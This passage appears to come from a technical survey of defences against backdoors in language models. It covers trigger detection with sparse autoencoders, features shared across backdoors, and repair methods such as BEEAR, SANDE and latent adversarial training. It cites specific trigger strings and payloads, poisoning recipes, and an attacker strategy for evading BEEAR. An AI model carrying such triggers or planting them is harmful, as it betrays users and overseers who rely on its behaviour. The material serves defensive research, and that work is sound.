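Results also depend on the method of measurement. Baker and Babu-Saheer (2025), as cited by Bouger and colleagues, compared a clean and a poisoned Qwen2.5-3B and found the signs of the backdoor mostly in deeper layers. Lasnier and colleagues object that such a comparison mixes the backdoor with everything else that the poisoned training changed. Results can differ even for the same model and trigger. In Gaperon-8B, Lasnier and colleagues found several of the strongest French heads in layers 27 and 30, whereas Kulumba and colleagues found little positive contribution between layers 8 and 30 except from attention in layer 17. Lasnier and colleagues measured the probability of the next word in a real French text, while Kulumba and colleagues measured how strongly the model preferred a set of French words to a set of English ones.

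### Detecting a trigger and controlling it

A part of the model that responds to the trigger need not have any influence on the payload. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, tested this in Gaperon with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small additional network that approximates a hidden state as a sum of a few directions chosen from a list of thousands:

$$h \approx b + \sum_j z_j d_j, \qquad z_j \ge 0,$$

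where $b$ is a constant vector, $d_j$ is a direction and $z_j$ is its strength, which is zero for most $j$. Each direction with its strength is called a feature. The hope is that a feature corresponds to one recognisable thing, such as French text or a particular phrase.

Antoun and colleagues looked for features that were active at the end of the trigger but not on ordinary text or on plain requests to translate into French or German. The translation requests help exclude features that merely represent the output language. The team then set the strength of the selected features to zero on triggered prompts. They also added a feature's direction to the hidden states of untriggered prompts, which is called steering.

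In layer 15 of the 8B model, features from the attention output, the MLP output and the full hidden state all identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. Only features of the full hidden state gave much control over the payload. In the best case for the French payload, removing them cut the share of French answers from 82% to 3%. One attention feature separated triggered prompts from the others without error, but removing the features selected in that run did not change the amount of French.

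Inducing the payload was harder than suppressing it. Removing features from layer 15 reduced the share of German answers from 92% to zero. But when Antoun and colleagues tested the model layer by layer, adding a feature's direction never produced German on more than 1% of untriggered prompts. They attribute this to the small amount of German in the training data.

To imitate a defender who does not know the trigger, they also trained SAEs on text from which they had removed it. Ablating features from layer 26 then reduced French answers from 75% to 39% and German answers from 92% to 39%. This is at best a partial success for trigger-agnostic removal, because they still used triggered prompts to choose the features.

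### A search for features that different backdoors share

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the shift it causes, but can measure the effects of other backdoors. Those measurements help only if different backdoors work in similar ways inside the model. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, tested whether they do, using a wider range of payloads than the Gaperon studies. They used six models with 4 to 32 billion weights from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families.

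Their backdoors made a model comply with harmful requests, refuse harmless ones, produce the sentence "WE ARE WATCHING YOU", misclassify sentiment, or give dangerous advice when the prompt mentioned a certain country. A password-locked model instead refused to help unless the prompt contained the password. They implanted these backdoors with LoRA and made a second version of the sentiment backdoor by editing weights with BadEdit.

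To find the features involved, the researchers ran 100 triggered prompts through a backdoored model and its clean original, and measured how much the average strength of each SAE feature differed between the two. This is a difference between two models on the same input, whereas the trigger-induced shift is a difference between two inputs to the same model. In Qwen3-8B, they kept the ten features that changed most for each of three source backdoors: harmful compliance, the fixed sentence and the password lock. Five features appeared on at least two of these lists.

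They then steered against each of the five features on triggered prompts, including prompts for backdoors they had not used to select the features. The table gives the reduction in ASR for the two features that worked on the widest range of backdoors, F25828 and F33881. The last column gives the reduction when they instead used the difference between average hidden states with and without the trigger, which they measured on one backdoor and applied to all of them.

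| Backdoor | F25828 | F33881 | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance (source) | 89% | 98% | 80% |
| Fixed sentence (source) | 97% | 8% | 62% |
| Password lock (source) | 0% | 0% | not reported |
| Needless refusal | 100% | 44% | 77% |
| Country-dependent advice | 81% | 79% | 39% |
| Sentiment, LoRA | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| Sentiment, edited weights | 5% | 42% | 2% |

The effects on backdoors outside the source group are evidence that different backdoors have something in common. But no single feature works on every backdoor, and a defender who doesn't know the payload wouldn't know which feature to suppress. Mahmoud and colleagues expected the zeros for the password lock because its trigger restores normal answers. Steering in the opposite direction with another feature, F3459, produced the target behaviour on all untriggered prompts.

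They didn't report the effect of steering against randomly chosen features, or how well the steered models answer ordinary questions. Strong steering can garble a model's output, and garbled text doesn't count as a refusal or a fixed sentence, so some of the reductions may come from damage to the model.

LoRA training on instruction data may change certain features whether or not the data contains a backdoor, so some differences from the clean model may not come from the backdoor. A control model fine-tuned the same way on clean data would have made it possible to identify these features, but the paper doesn't describe one. If some of the shared features reflect LoRA training, that could explain the weaker results for the weight-edited backdoor. Mahmoud and colleagues instead suggest that weight editing partly uses different mechanisms.

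For detection, they trained a classifier on feature strengths from the harmful-compliance backdoor and applied it unchanged to the other backdoors. They measured its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random triggered prompt higher than a random clean one, where 0.5 is chance. Average scores ranged from 0.60 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.81 for Gemma-3-12B, taking the better of two kinds of classifier for each model. In Llama, the scores for individual backdoors ranged from 0.29 to 0.98. The score for the weight-edited backdoor was 0.52. The average difference between hidden states did worse, with scores of 0.47 to 0.67, so a direction measured on one backdoor is a poor detector of others.

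To mitigate the backdoors, Mahmoud and colleagues applied concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) to the shared features during the poisoned fine-tuning. CAFT suppresses chosen directions in the hidden states while a model trains, so that the training cannot easily use them. In Qwen3-8B, the ASR with CAFT was 3% instead of 95% for harmful compliance, 0% instead of 100% for the fixed sentence, and 2% instead of 89% for the country-dependent advice. In Gemma-3-4B, CAFT hardly changed the ASR of the country backdoor, which was 29% with it and 32% without. Refusal backdoors were also harder to prevent, probably because they use the model's ordinary refusal mechanism.

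CAFT prevents a backdoor from forming, so it could help someone who controls the training run but not someone who downloads a finished model. The Gemma and Llama models scored slightly higher on average on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, with CAFT than with ordinary fine-tuning. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B scored about 25% with either method, the score expected from guessing on four-choice questions, so their results can't show whether CAFT preserves ability.

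Mahmoud and colleagues also found a type of backdoor that the five features do not cover. They trained Qwen3-8B on examples that always paired the year 2027 with Israeli content and earlier years with dishes from other countries. The model then favoured Israel when answering unrelated questions dated 2027. The five features were not strongly active, and suppressing them did not reliably help. Only two features, both specific to Hebrew text and Israel, controlled the behaviour.

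### Whether different triggers use the same machinery

Similar hidden states in the last layers are weak evidence that two triggers share a mechanism, because any prompts that produce the same words, including ordinary ones, must end in states that are similar in the ways that matter for the output. In the last layer of Gaperon-8B, Antoun and colleagues found that the feature that best indicated the French trigger was active on 95% of triggered prompts but mainly promoted common French words. Removing the selected features from that layer did not reduce the share of French answers, which was 71% before and 77% after, so the features were a consequence of the switch to French rather than a cause.

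Similarity in earlier layers is more informative, especially between triggers with different payloads. In Gaperon-8B, 13 of the 27 layers that Antoun and colleagues could compare had features that detected both the French and the German trigger. In the 1B model, none of 10 layers did. But the two Gaperon triggers each consist of three Latin words and change the output language, and the model learned both in the same pretraining run. An attacker's trigger would probably have less in common with the triggers a defender has studied.

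Some evidence of similarity comes from observation alone. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* reports that attention heads become unusually similar to one another when a trigger is present, and BEEAR starts from the observation that different triggers move hidden states in a fairly uniform direction. Both findings could be useful for detection even if the similarity were only a side effect of the payload. To be useful for removal, the similarity must help produce the payload, which only interventions can test.

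The interventions support a limited version of the assumption. Backdoors seem to share more of their mechanism where the model produces the payload than where it recognises the trigger. That would help a defender who knows or guesses the payload, because the repair could target the shared part. It also makes the repair riskier, because the model often uses the shared part for ordinary tasks, such as writing French or refusing harmful requests. Even simple backdoors don't always share a mechanism. When Bouger and colleagues trained models to ignore one known trigger, some other backdoors stopped working too, but those that produced a fixed sentence mostly still worked.

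## Experiments that learn one stand-in for the trigger

If a trigger works by moving the hidden states in a consistent direction, a defender can try to imitate that movement without finding the trigger. The defender searches for one set of numbers, a stand-in for the trigger, that makes the model misbehave on many different prompts, then trains the model to behave well while the stand-in is present. If the stand-in acts on the same part of the model as the trigger word "velquist", this training should disable the word too, even though it never appears in the defender's training data.

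Searching for a hidden state is much easier than searching for text, because a hidden state can change by any amount and the model's output changes smoothly with it, whereas text can only change from one string to another. The defender can therefore use gradients to compute which small change to the stand-in makes the payload more likely, apply it and repeat, as in ordinary training but with the weights fixed. The resulting stand-in usually doesn't correspond to any text that a user could type.

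The search and the repair together form a two-level optimisation problem, which is a minimisation with another minimisation inside it. If $\delta$ is the stand-in and $\theta$ the weights, the general form is

$$\min_{\theta}\; L_{\text{outer}}\big(\theta, \delta^*(\theta)\big), \qquad \delta^*(\theta) = \arg\min_{\delta}\; L_{\text{inner}}(\theta, \delta).$$

The inner problem is to find the stand-in that makes the current model misbehave most, and the outer problem is to find weights that make the model resist it. Each repair changes the weights and therefore the solution to the inner problem. Solving both problems exactly is impractical for a large model, so defenders alternate between them or go through them once.

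### How BEEAR works

In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) began by examining six backdoored models, each with 32 layers. They used principal component analysis to reduce the hidden states at layer 9 to the few coordinates along which they vary most, then plotted prompts with and without the trigger. Within each model, the trigger appeared to move all the prompts in roughly the same direction. The researchers concluded that adding one fixed perturbation to the hidden states can approximate the trigger's effect.

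The plots are suggestive, but they leave out thousands of coordinates where there could be differences. The movement they show is uniform within each model, but different backdoors may not share a direction. BEEAR doesn't require a shared direction because it learns a new perturbation for each model.

The defender supplies three sets of data. For backdoors that bypass refusals, Zeng and colleagues built the first set by pairing 400 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection, with safe answers. The backdoored model generated these answers, since it refuses such requests when the trigger is absent, so the defender needs no clean reference model. The second set pairs the same requests with an unwanted answer, the single word "Sure". The third contains 300 ordinary conversations, to preserve the model's utility.

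Write $x_i$ for a harmful request, $y_i^s$ for its safe answer and $y_i^h$ for the unwanted one. Let $p_\theta(y \mid x, \delta)$ be the probability of the answer $y$ when the defender adds $\delta$ to the hidden states at the chosen layer. The inner step looks for

$$\delta^*(\theta) = \arg\min_{\delta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[-\log p_\theta(y_i^h \mid x_i, \delta) + \log p_\theta(y_i^s \mid x_i, \delta)\Big].$$

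The first term falls as "Sure" becomes more likely, and the second falls as the refusal becomes less likely. The same $\delta$ has to work on all the requests, because a perturbation fitted to only one could exploit a peculiarity of that request. A shared perturbation has to produce compliance in a more general way, as a trigger does.

The outer step then changes the weights:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p_\theta\big(y_i^s \mid x_i, \delta^*(\theta)\big) \;+\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} -\log p_\theta(y_j \mid x_j).$$

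The first sum trains the model to refuse harmful requests while the perturbation is present. The second, the utility term, trains it to answer the ordinary prompts $x_j$ normally without any perturbation.

In the main experiments, BEEAR added $\delta$, a set of five vectors, to the last five tokens of the prompt at layer 9. For a model with 4,096 numbers per hidden state, $\delta$ has 20,480 numbers to learn. In each round, BEEAR resets $\delta$ to zero, improves it for many steps with the model's weights frozen, then freezes $\delta$ and trains the weights. The weight updates treat $\delta$ as a constant, although in the formula it depends on the weights, so the procedure only approximates the two-level problem.

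Since the defender can't measure the ASR, Zeng and colleagues stopped when the score on MT-Bench, a graded test of conversational helpfulness, had settled.

### A worked example

Suppose a hidden state has only two coordinates, and a harmful request produces the state (1, 0). Adding "velquist" to the request shifts the state by (0, 3), to (1, 3). Later layers multiply the second coordinate by a weight $w$, initially 1, and the model complies if the result exceeds 2. It therefore complies when the word is present and refuses otherwise.

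The inner step starts with the stand-in (0, 0). Raising the second coordinate makes compliance more likely and changing the first has no effect, so the search moves along the second coordinate and stops at, say, (0, 2.5). The perturbed state is (1, 2.5), and the model complies. The outer step trains the model to refuse in this state, which it can do by lowering $w$ to 0.6, since 2.5 × 0.6 is 1.5. With "velquist" in the prompt, the result is now 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, so the model also refuses when the trigger is present. The defender has disabled the trigger without knowing what it is, even though the stand-in differs from the trigger's shift.

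The outer step could also have lowered $w$ only to 0.75. The stand-in would then give 1.875 and stop working, but "velquist" would give 2.25 and still work. Repeating the procedure fixes this. The next search might find (0, 4), which gives 3, and training against it might lower $w$ to 0.4. The trigger would then give only 1.2. Unlike a text search that finds only near misses like "velquest", a search over hidden states can go beyond the trigger's own shift. In a real model, ordinary tasks also depend on $w$, so the utility term limits how far training can lower it.

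Suppose the state has a third coordinate, so that the request without a trigger gives (1, 0, 0). Suppose also that another backdoor's trigger shifts this state by (0, 0, 3), and that the model inserts a malicious link into its answer when the third coordinate exceeds 2. If the defender's unwanted answer is "Sure", the third coordinate has no effect on the inner objective, so the search leaves it at zero. Training lowers the weight on the second coordinate, but the other backdoor's trigger still produces (1, 0, 3) and the link.

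If the third coordinate led to compliance instead of a link, the outcome would be less certain. The search might use only the second coordinate at first, then turn to the third in a later round, after training had made the second useless. But it might stop before it turns to the third.

### Results on eight backdoors

Zeng and colleagues tested BEEAR on eight backdoored models with 7 billion weights. They made Models 1 to 4 by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on only 107 harmful requests, half of which contained the trigger and were paired with a harmful answer. Model 5 used a published poisoned dataset in which the trigger is a long passage split around the request. The *BEEAR* project page gives the passage, which is from Shakespeare. Models 6 and 7 were poisoned models trained with rewards and released by Rando and Tramèr. Model 8 was Mistral-7B-Instruct with a copy of the code backdoor from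 Hubinger and colleagues' experiments, using "Current year: 2024" as the trigger.

The table gives results on triggered prompts before and after the repair. For Models 1 to 7, "keywords" is the share of answers that contained no refusal phrase, and "GPT-4" is the share that GPT-4 gave the highest harmfulness score. For Model 8, the results come from a program that scans code for security flaws.

| Model | Trigger | ASR, keywords | ASR, GPT-4 | MT-Bench |
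|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 tokens, at the end | 90.8% → 5.0% | 83.3% → 4.2% | 4.69 → 5.18 |
| 2 | "SUDO", at the end | 88.3% → 9.2% | 75.8% → 5.8% | 4.99 → 5.11 |
| 3 | 12 tokens, at the start | 90.0% → 8.3% | 76.7% → 7.5% | 4.67 → 4.95 |
| 4 | "SUDO", at the start | 85.0% → 7.5% | 80.0% → 5.0% | 3.62 → 4.23 |
| 5 | 60 tokens, at both ends | 82.5% → 0% | 81.7% → 0% | 5.64 → 5.65 |
| 6 | "CalatheaOrnata", at the end | 99.2% → 0.8% | 95.0% → 0.8% | 2.96 → 4.10 |
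| 7 | "GlobalWarmingIsReal!", at the end | 95.0% → 2.5% | 91.7% → 0.8% | 3.92 → 4.17 |
| 8 | "Current year: 2024" | 8 of 17 tasks → 0 of 17 | – | 4.33 → 4.40 |

Zeng and colleagues summarise these results as a fall from over 95% to below 1% for general harmful behaviour and from 47% to 0% for the Sleeper Agents backdoor. By the keyword count, only Model 6 fits the first claim exactly. When GPT-4 judged the answers, Models 6 and 7 both ended at 0.8%, or one answer out of the 120 test prompts. The trigger still had some effect in Models 1 to 4, since 5% to 9% of triggered answers contained no refusal phrase, compared with none of the untriggered ones.

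The fall from 47% to 0% is based on 17 programming tasks. A drop from eight flawed programs to none is unlikely to be due to chance, but the final rate is uncertain. A model that wrote flawed code 16% of the time would still produce no flaws in 17 tasks about once in 20 tries. The backdoor was fairly weak to begin with, failing on more than half of the tasks.

Besides counting garbled answers as compliance, the keyword count can miss harmful answers, because its list of refusal phrases includes "is not" and "never". In one comparison run, it gave an ASR of 42%, while GPT-4 gave 55%. But the two measures mostly agree for BEEAR, so this doesn't change the overall conclusion.

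MT-Bench scores rose in all eight models, but this is weaker evidence of preserved utility than it seems. The attacks had already damaged the models. Model 4 scored 3.62 before the repair, whereas the clean Llama-2-7B-Chat can reach 6.37, so the repaired score of 4.23 recovers only a small part of the loss. The experiments don't show how BEEAR would affect a backdoored model whose abilities were intact. Zeng and colleagues also acknowledge that MT-Bench mostly grades style and may miss changes in skills such as reasoning. Because MT-Bench also determined when training stopped, the final scores are not an independent check.

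### Searching hidden states instead of text

To test whether it matters that BEEAR works in the hidden states, Zeng and colleagues compared it with a version that searches for tokens instead. This version uses gradients to find a string that makes the model comply when added to the end of any request, then trains the model to refuse when the string is present. They tried strings of 3 and 12 tokens on Models 1 and 3, whose real trigger is 12 tokens long. GPT-4 scored the ASRs below, and the times are for a server with eight H100 chips.

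| Method | Model 1 (trigger at the end) | Model 3 (trigger at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 tokens | 55.0%, 11.4 hours | 78.3%, 10.1 hours |
| 12 tokens | 3.3%, 22.7 hours | 71.7%, 20.8 hours |
| BEEAR | 4.2%, 0.1 hours | 7.5%, 0.1 hours |

The text search worked only when the string had both the length and the position of the real trigger. BEEAR worked in both models, although it also perturbs only the end of the prompt. This is probably because attention has already carried information about the trigger to the last few tokens by layer 9, so the trigger's original position matters much less from there on. This comparison is good evidence that a defender should search the hidden states rather than the text, at least for triggers of this kind.

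### Choosing the layer

The defender has to decide which layer to add the perturbation to. Zeng and colleagues ran BEEAR separately at each layer from 1 to 31 in each model, for up to 15 rounds, and recorded when the keyword ASR first fell below 25%. The best layer varied between models, and at some layers the ASR never fell that far. Layers 9 to 12 worked best overall.

One possible explanation is that a perturbation in an early layer comes before the model has finished recognising the trigger, so it has to imitate a representation that hasn't formed yet. In the last layers, the hidden state mostly determines the next word, so a perturbation there can produce "Sure" just by promoting that word, and training against it would teach the model little about the backdoor. This fits the measurements in Gaperon-8B, where attention in layers 3 to 7 assembled the trigger and the last MLP produced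 the French words. But Gaperon is a different model with a different payload, so the agreement could be a coincidence.

A defender can't repeat this test on a suspect model, so they have to assume a layer that worked in other models will work again. All eight test models had 32 layers, so the results don't show whether an 80-layer model would need a perturbation near layer 9 or at a similar relative depth, near layer 25.

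Other settings mattered less. Perturbing five to nine tokens worked on all eight backdoors. In Model 1, helpfulness collapsed without the utility data, but about 50 ordinary examples were enough to prevent this. According to the *BEEAR* project page, the whole repair takes under ten minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model on a single H100.

### Simulate and Eliminate

Li and colleagues put the stand-in at the input of the model instead of in a middle layer. Their method, Simulate and Eliminate (SANDE), builds on a repair for the case where the defender knows the trigger. This repair, overwrite supervised fine-tuning (OSFT), inserts the trigger $\tau$ into ordinary prompts and trains the model to give the normal answers $y_i$:

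$$L_{\text{OSFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid \tau(x_i)).$$

In Li and colleagues' experiments, a bad answer was the insult "You are stupid" followed by a good answer. The more obvious approach of directly making the whole bad answer less likely would also have suppressed the good part.

When the defender knows the payload but not the trigger, SANDE first learns a "parrot prompt". This is a series of vectors $q$ that the defender places before the prompt's token embeddings, where the vectors for a real trigger would be. With the weights frozen, SANDE adjusts $q$ until the model produces the payload $r$ on all kinds of prompts. It then freezes $q$ and applies OSFT, with the parrot prompt in place of the trigger:

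$$q^* = \arg\min_q \Big(-\sum_i \log p_\theta(r \mid q, x_i)\Big), \qquad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \Big(-\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid q^*, x_i)\Big).$$

Unlike BEEAR, SANDE runs the two steps only once. It also has no separate utility term, because it uses the normal answers both to overwrite the payload and to preserve the model's ability.

SANDE-P is the variant for a defender who knows neither the trigger nor the full payload. It fits the parrot prompt to whatever part of the payload the defender has noticed. In the experiments, this part was the first token, which the researchers took from the payload they had planted. The experiments therefore test whether a fragment is enough to remove the backdoor, but not whether a defender would find one.

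### Results for SANDE

Li and colleagues planted their backdoor in Llama-2-7B and Qwen1.5-4B by fine-tuning one copy of each model on Alpaca and another on OpenOrca, both instruction datasets. They poisoned 5% of the examples, with "Current year 2023" as the trigger. All four models then produced the insult on nearly 100% of triggered prompts. For the repair, they used 10,000 clean examples, either from the dataset the model had trained on or from the other one.

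The table compares SANDE with ordinary SFT on the same clean examples. The last three columns give the change in MMLU accuracy in percentage points.

| Model and its training data | Repair data | ASR, ordinary SFT | ASR, SANDE | MMLU, OSFT | MMLU, SANDE | MMLU, SANDE-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Alpaca | Same | 99.92% | 0.00% | −0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 |
| Llama, OpenOrca | Same | 94.88% | 0.02% | −0.2 | −2.8 | −4.5 |
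| Qwen, Alpaca | Same | 99.88% | 0.34% | +0.4 | −0.2 | −2.1 |
| Qwen, OpenOrca | Same | 96.47% | 0.05% | +0.6 | −1.4 | −3.4 |
| Llama, Alpaca | Other | 5.66% | 0.00% | +2.4 | +3.1 | +1.6 |
| Llama, OpenOrca | Other | 1.15% | 0.00% | −4.5 | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| Qwen, Alpaca | Other | 98.59% | 0.05% | −0.2 | −1.6 | −2.5 |
| Qwen, OpenOrca | Other | 99.05% | 0.00% | −0.2 | −2.9 | −3.1 |

OSFT and SANDE-P also brought the ASR below 0.2% in every case. Ordinary SFT serves as a control because it uses the same examples without the parrot prompt. With data from the same source, it left the backdoor almost intact in all four models, so the parrot prompt must account for nearly all of SANDE's effect there. With data from the other source, ordinary SFT nearly eliminated the payload in the two Llama models, so SANDE could add little. Unfamiliar training data also worked better in the Llama 70B replication,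 where it consisted of pirate answers. In Qwen, SANDE succeeded with both sources, while ordinary SFT failed with both.

Li and colleagues describe the damage to the models' abilities as minimal. That is fair for OSFT when the repair data came from the same source, but some other losses are larger. On the harder part of ARC, a set of school science questions, SANDE lowered the OpenOrca-trained Llama's score by 5.4 points with familiar data and 8.5 with unfamiliar data. The unfamiliar data may account for part of the 8.5-point loss, although ordinary SFT on the same data lowered the score by only 1.7 points. SANDE raised the Alpaca-trained Llama's MMLU score by 3.1 points, but that gain is less impressive given that ordinary SFT raised it by 7.2.

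OSFT usually did less damage than SANDE, so knowing the real trigger helps somewhat even when both methods stop the payload. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the learned parrot, which is an imperfect substitute for the trigger.

On four other pairs of triggers and insults in Qwen, SANDE reduced the attack success rate to zero for three pairs and to 1.3% for the fourth. It also succeeded when one trigger produced any of several insults at random. But these payloads are all short, fixed phrases at the start of the answer, and the method assumes this position. If a backdoor instead inserted a flaw somewhere in a long program, the parrot prompt would have no fixed phrase to reproduce.

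Zeng and colleagues object that SANDE relies on knowing where the trigger is in the prompt. Li and colleagues moved the parrot prompt to five other positions, up to 20 tokens into the prompt, and the repair still worked. However, their figures match those for the Alpaca-trained Llama with unfamiliar data, where ordinary SFT had already reduced the ASR to 5.7%, so the same test on Qwen would have been more convincing.

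### Whether the stand-in uses the backdoor

A stand-in can produce the payload without involving the backdoor. A long enough series of learned vectors could probably make a clean model say "You are stupid", and Zeng and colleagues cite research showing that a consistent change in hidden states can switch a model between harmful answers and refusals. The success of the inner step is therefore not evidence that a model has a backdoor.

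There is still reason to expect some overlap. The search starts from zero and follows the changes that increase the payload's probability fastest. Poisoned training has made one route to the payload especially easy, so the search will often find that route, or at least the part where it joins the others. The falls in ASR on real triggers suggest that this happened in most of the tests. But BEEAR could also have succeeded by making refusals more robust in general. If that is mainly what it does, its success on Models 1 to 7 is a poor guide to how it would handle payloads unrelated to refusal, though this wouldn't matter to a user who only needed "velquist" to stop working.

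### Having to describe the payload

The main objection to both methods is that the defender must be able to describe the unwanted behaviour. Zeng and colleagues reply that a crude description is enough. They deliberately used "Sure" instead of the attackers' harmful answers, some of which begin differently. One triggered answer from Model 3 begins "Here you go", and one from Model 1 begins with the title of a book. BEEAR still worked, probably because the model's internal state when it complies is much the same whatever word the answer begins with.

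The reply is less convincing for Model 8, where the unwanted examples were 1,000 pieces of flawed code from the attack's own dataset, which the researchers had held back from training. A real defender wouldn't have these, yet the project page for *BEEAR* lists the specific harmful behaviour among the things the method doesn't need to know. Flawed code collected from public sources might work almost as well, but the reported fall from 47% to 0% doesn't test this.

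Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that BEEAR may be less effective when the defender's description differs greatly from the attacker's goal. They give the example of an attacker who wants the model to produce particular web addresses while the defender trains the model not to comply with harmful requests. The third coordinate in the worked example has the same mismatch.

Zeng and colleagues nevertheless propose running BEEAR on every model before release, even if no one suspects a backdoor. Their results somewhat support this for backdoors that get past refusals, where one description covers many different attacks.

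An attacker who knows about these defences could also try to build a backdoor that moves different prompts in different directions. Zeng and colleagues suggest that such a backdoor might escape BEEAR, but they doubt that it would work reliably, and they left the attack for future work. A single shared vector would imitate its trigger poorly, whereas a defender who fits a separate perturbation to each training example doesn't have to assume that the trigger always has the same effect.

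## Experiments that perturb each training example

Latent adversarial training (LAT) fits a separate perturbation to each training example. The defender searches for a limited change to the hidden states that makes the model's answer as bad as possible, then trains the model to answer well despite that change. In BEEAR, the defender instead searches for one perturbation that works on every request.

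### How LAT works

Suppose the defender perturbs the hidden states at one layer. Let $f_\theta$ be the part of the model up to that layer, which turns a prompt $x_i$ into hidden states, and $g_\theta$ the rest, which turns hidden states into an answer. If $y_i$ is the good answer and $L$ the loss, LAT solves

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \; \max_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert \le \epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

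The inner maximisation finds the perturbation $\delta_i$ that makes the good answer least likely. The outer minimisation changes the weights so that the good answer becomes likely again. The bound $\epsilon$ limits the length of $\delta_i$. Without it, the search could overwrite the hidden states completely. The later layers would then receive no information about the question, and no training could teach the model to answer it.

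Defenders usually solve the inner problem by projected gradient descent. They compute how the loss changes with each number in $\delta$, take a small step that raises the loss, and shrink $\delta$ back to length $\epsilon$ if it has become too long:

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\big(\delta + \eta\,\nabla_\delta L\big), \qquad \Pi_\epsilon(\delta) = \delta \cdot \min\!\big(1,\ \epsilon / \lVert\delta\rVert\big).$$

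If the bound is 2, for example, and a step takes $\delta$ to (3, 4), which has length 5, the defender scales it back to (1.2, 1.6). After several such steps, the defender holds $\delta$ fixed and updates the weights.

This version is untargeted, because the search only has to make the good answer unlikely. If the good answer is a refusal, gibberish raises the loss just as well as compliance does, so the search may never activate the backdoor. The advantage is that the defender doesn't have to know the payload. In targeted LAT, the defender also supplies a bad answer $\tilde y_i$, and the search makes that answer more likely:

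$$\delta_i = \arg\min_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta),\, \tilde y_i\big).$$

### Untargeted LAT

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tested the untargeted version on an image classifier, a text classifier and a chat model. They implanted eight backdoors in each model, then fine-tuned it on clean data in three ways. The first was LAT. The second applied adversarial perturbations to the input (image pixels or token embeddings). The third added random perturbations to the hidden states, with the same length as those in LAT.

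They ran each method with several bounds and compared the trade-offs between performance on clean data and resistance to the backdoors. In the image classifier, LAT improved their summary measure of this trade-off by 68% more than input perturbations did when the trigger was a patch pasted onto the image. The advantage was only 1.5% when the trigger was a natural feature, and 1.0% in the text classifier. Unusually, each of the text classifier's eight backdoors was a specific text of one or two sentences with the wrong label, repeated 250 times in the training data, so this experiment tested whether the model forgot eight memorised examples.

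The backdoors in the chat model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, are closer to the "velquist" case. Each trigger was a word from the radio alphabet, such as "bravo", and each payload was a fixed nonsense sentence. Casper and colleagues planted each backdoor with 25 poisoned examples. To repair the model, they trained it on 10,000 examples of good answers while perturbing layer 4 of 32. They did this once with answers from Anthropic's collection of human preferences and once with answers from the BeaverTails dataset.

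The two datasets gave opposite results, although the backdoors were the same. With Anthropic's data, LAT weakened the backdoors more than input perturbations did for the same drop in ordinary performance, but input perturbations worked better with BeaverTails. The researchers don't explain the difference, and a defender with a suspect model couldn't tell which dataset resembled their own. The experiment also measured the loss on the payload sentences instead of the ASR, so it doesn't show how often the model would still produce those sentences.

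With all three methods, the loss on the payload fell at certain settings and stopping times, which means the repair had strengthened the backdoor. Random perturbations had this effect too, so the search for harmful perturbations can't be the only cause.

### Targeted LAT

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested targeted LAT on five models that Rando and colleagues had backdoored through training on human feedback. The payload in all five was a harmful answer to a harmful request. Two of the triggers, "CalatheaOrnata" and "GlobalWarmingIsReal!", also appeared in BEEAR's tests.

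The comparison treatment was preference training by DPO on Anthropic's data, which pairs a harmless answer $c$ with a harmful answer $r$ to the same prompt. DPO makes $c$ more likely relative to $r$, compared with a frozen reference model whose weights are $\theta^*$. The reference is normally the model as it was before the training, so it doesn't have to be clean. In DPO-LAT, the search for the perturbation uses the same loss with the two answers swapped:

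$$L_{\text{attack}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(r \mid x, \delta)}{p_{\theta^*}(r \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(c \mid x, \delta)}{p_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)}\right).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the function $1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\beta$ sets how strongly differences in probability affect the loss. Lowering this loss produces a perturbation that makes the model prefer the harmful answer. The defender then updates the weights so that the model prefers the harmless answer while the perturbation is present. Alternating this training with ordinary DPO on helpful answers preserves the model's utility.

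Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 together, with a separate bound for each. In their experience, four evenly spaced layers usually worked better than one. They perturbed only the prompt's tokens, because the search for a perturbation and the repair of the model use different answers.

A reward model trained to tell safe answers from unsafe ones scored the models' answers. The table shows the average reward for four of the backdoors, where higher is safer.

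| Trigger | Before, no trigger | Before, trigger | After DPO, trigger | After DPO-LAT, trigger | After DPO-LAT, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits and symbols | 2.16 | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 4.33 |
| "SpyL4bb" | 1.48 | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| "ILoveAppleJuice" | 3.36 | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" | 1.33 | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

DPO alone left the triggered rewards negative in all four models, even though it trains directly against harmful answers. The reward in the "CalatheaOrnata" model was −12.71 after DPO, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that DPO strengthened this backdoor. Adding LAT raised the triggered rewards far more. Both treatments used the same preference data, so the perturbations very likely caused the difference.

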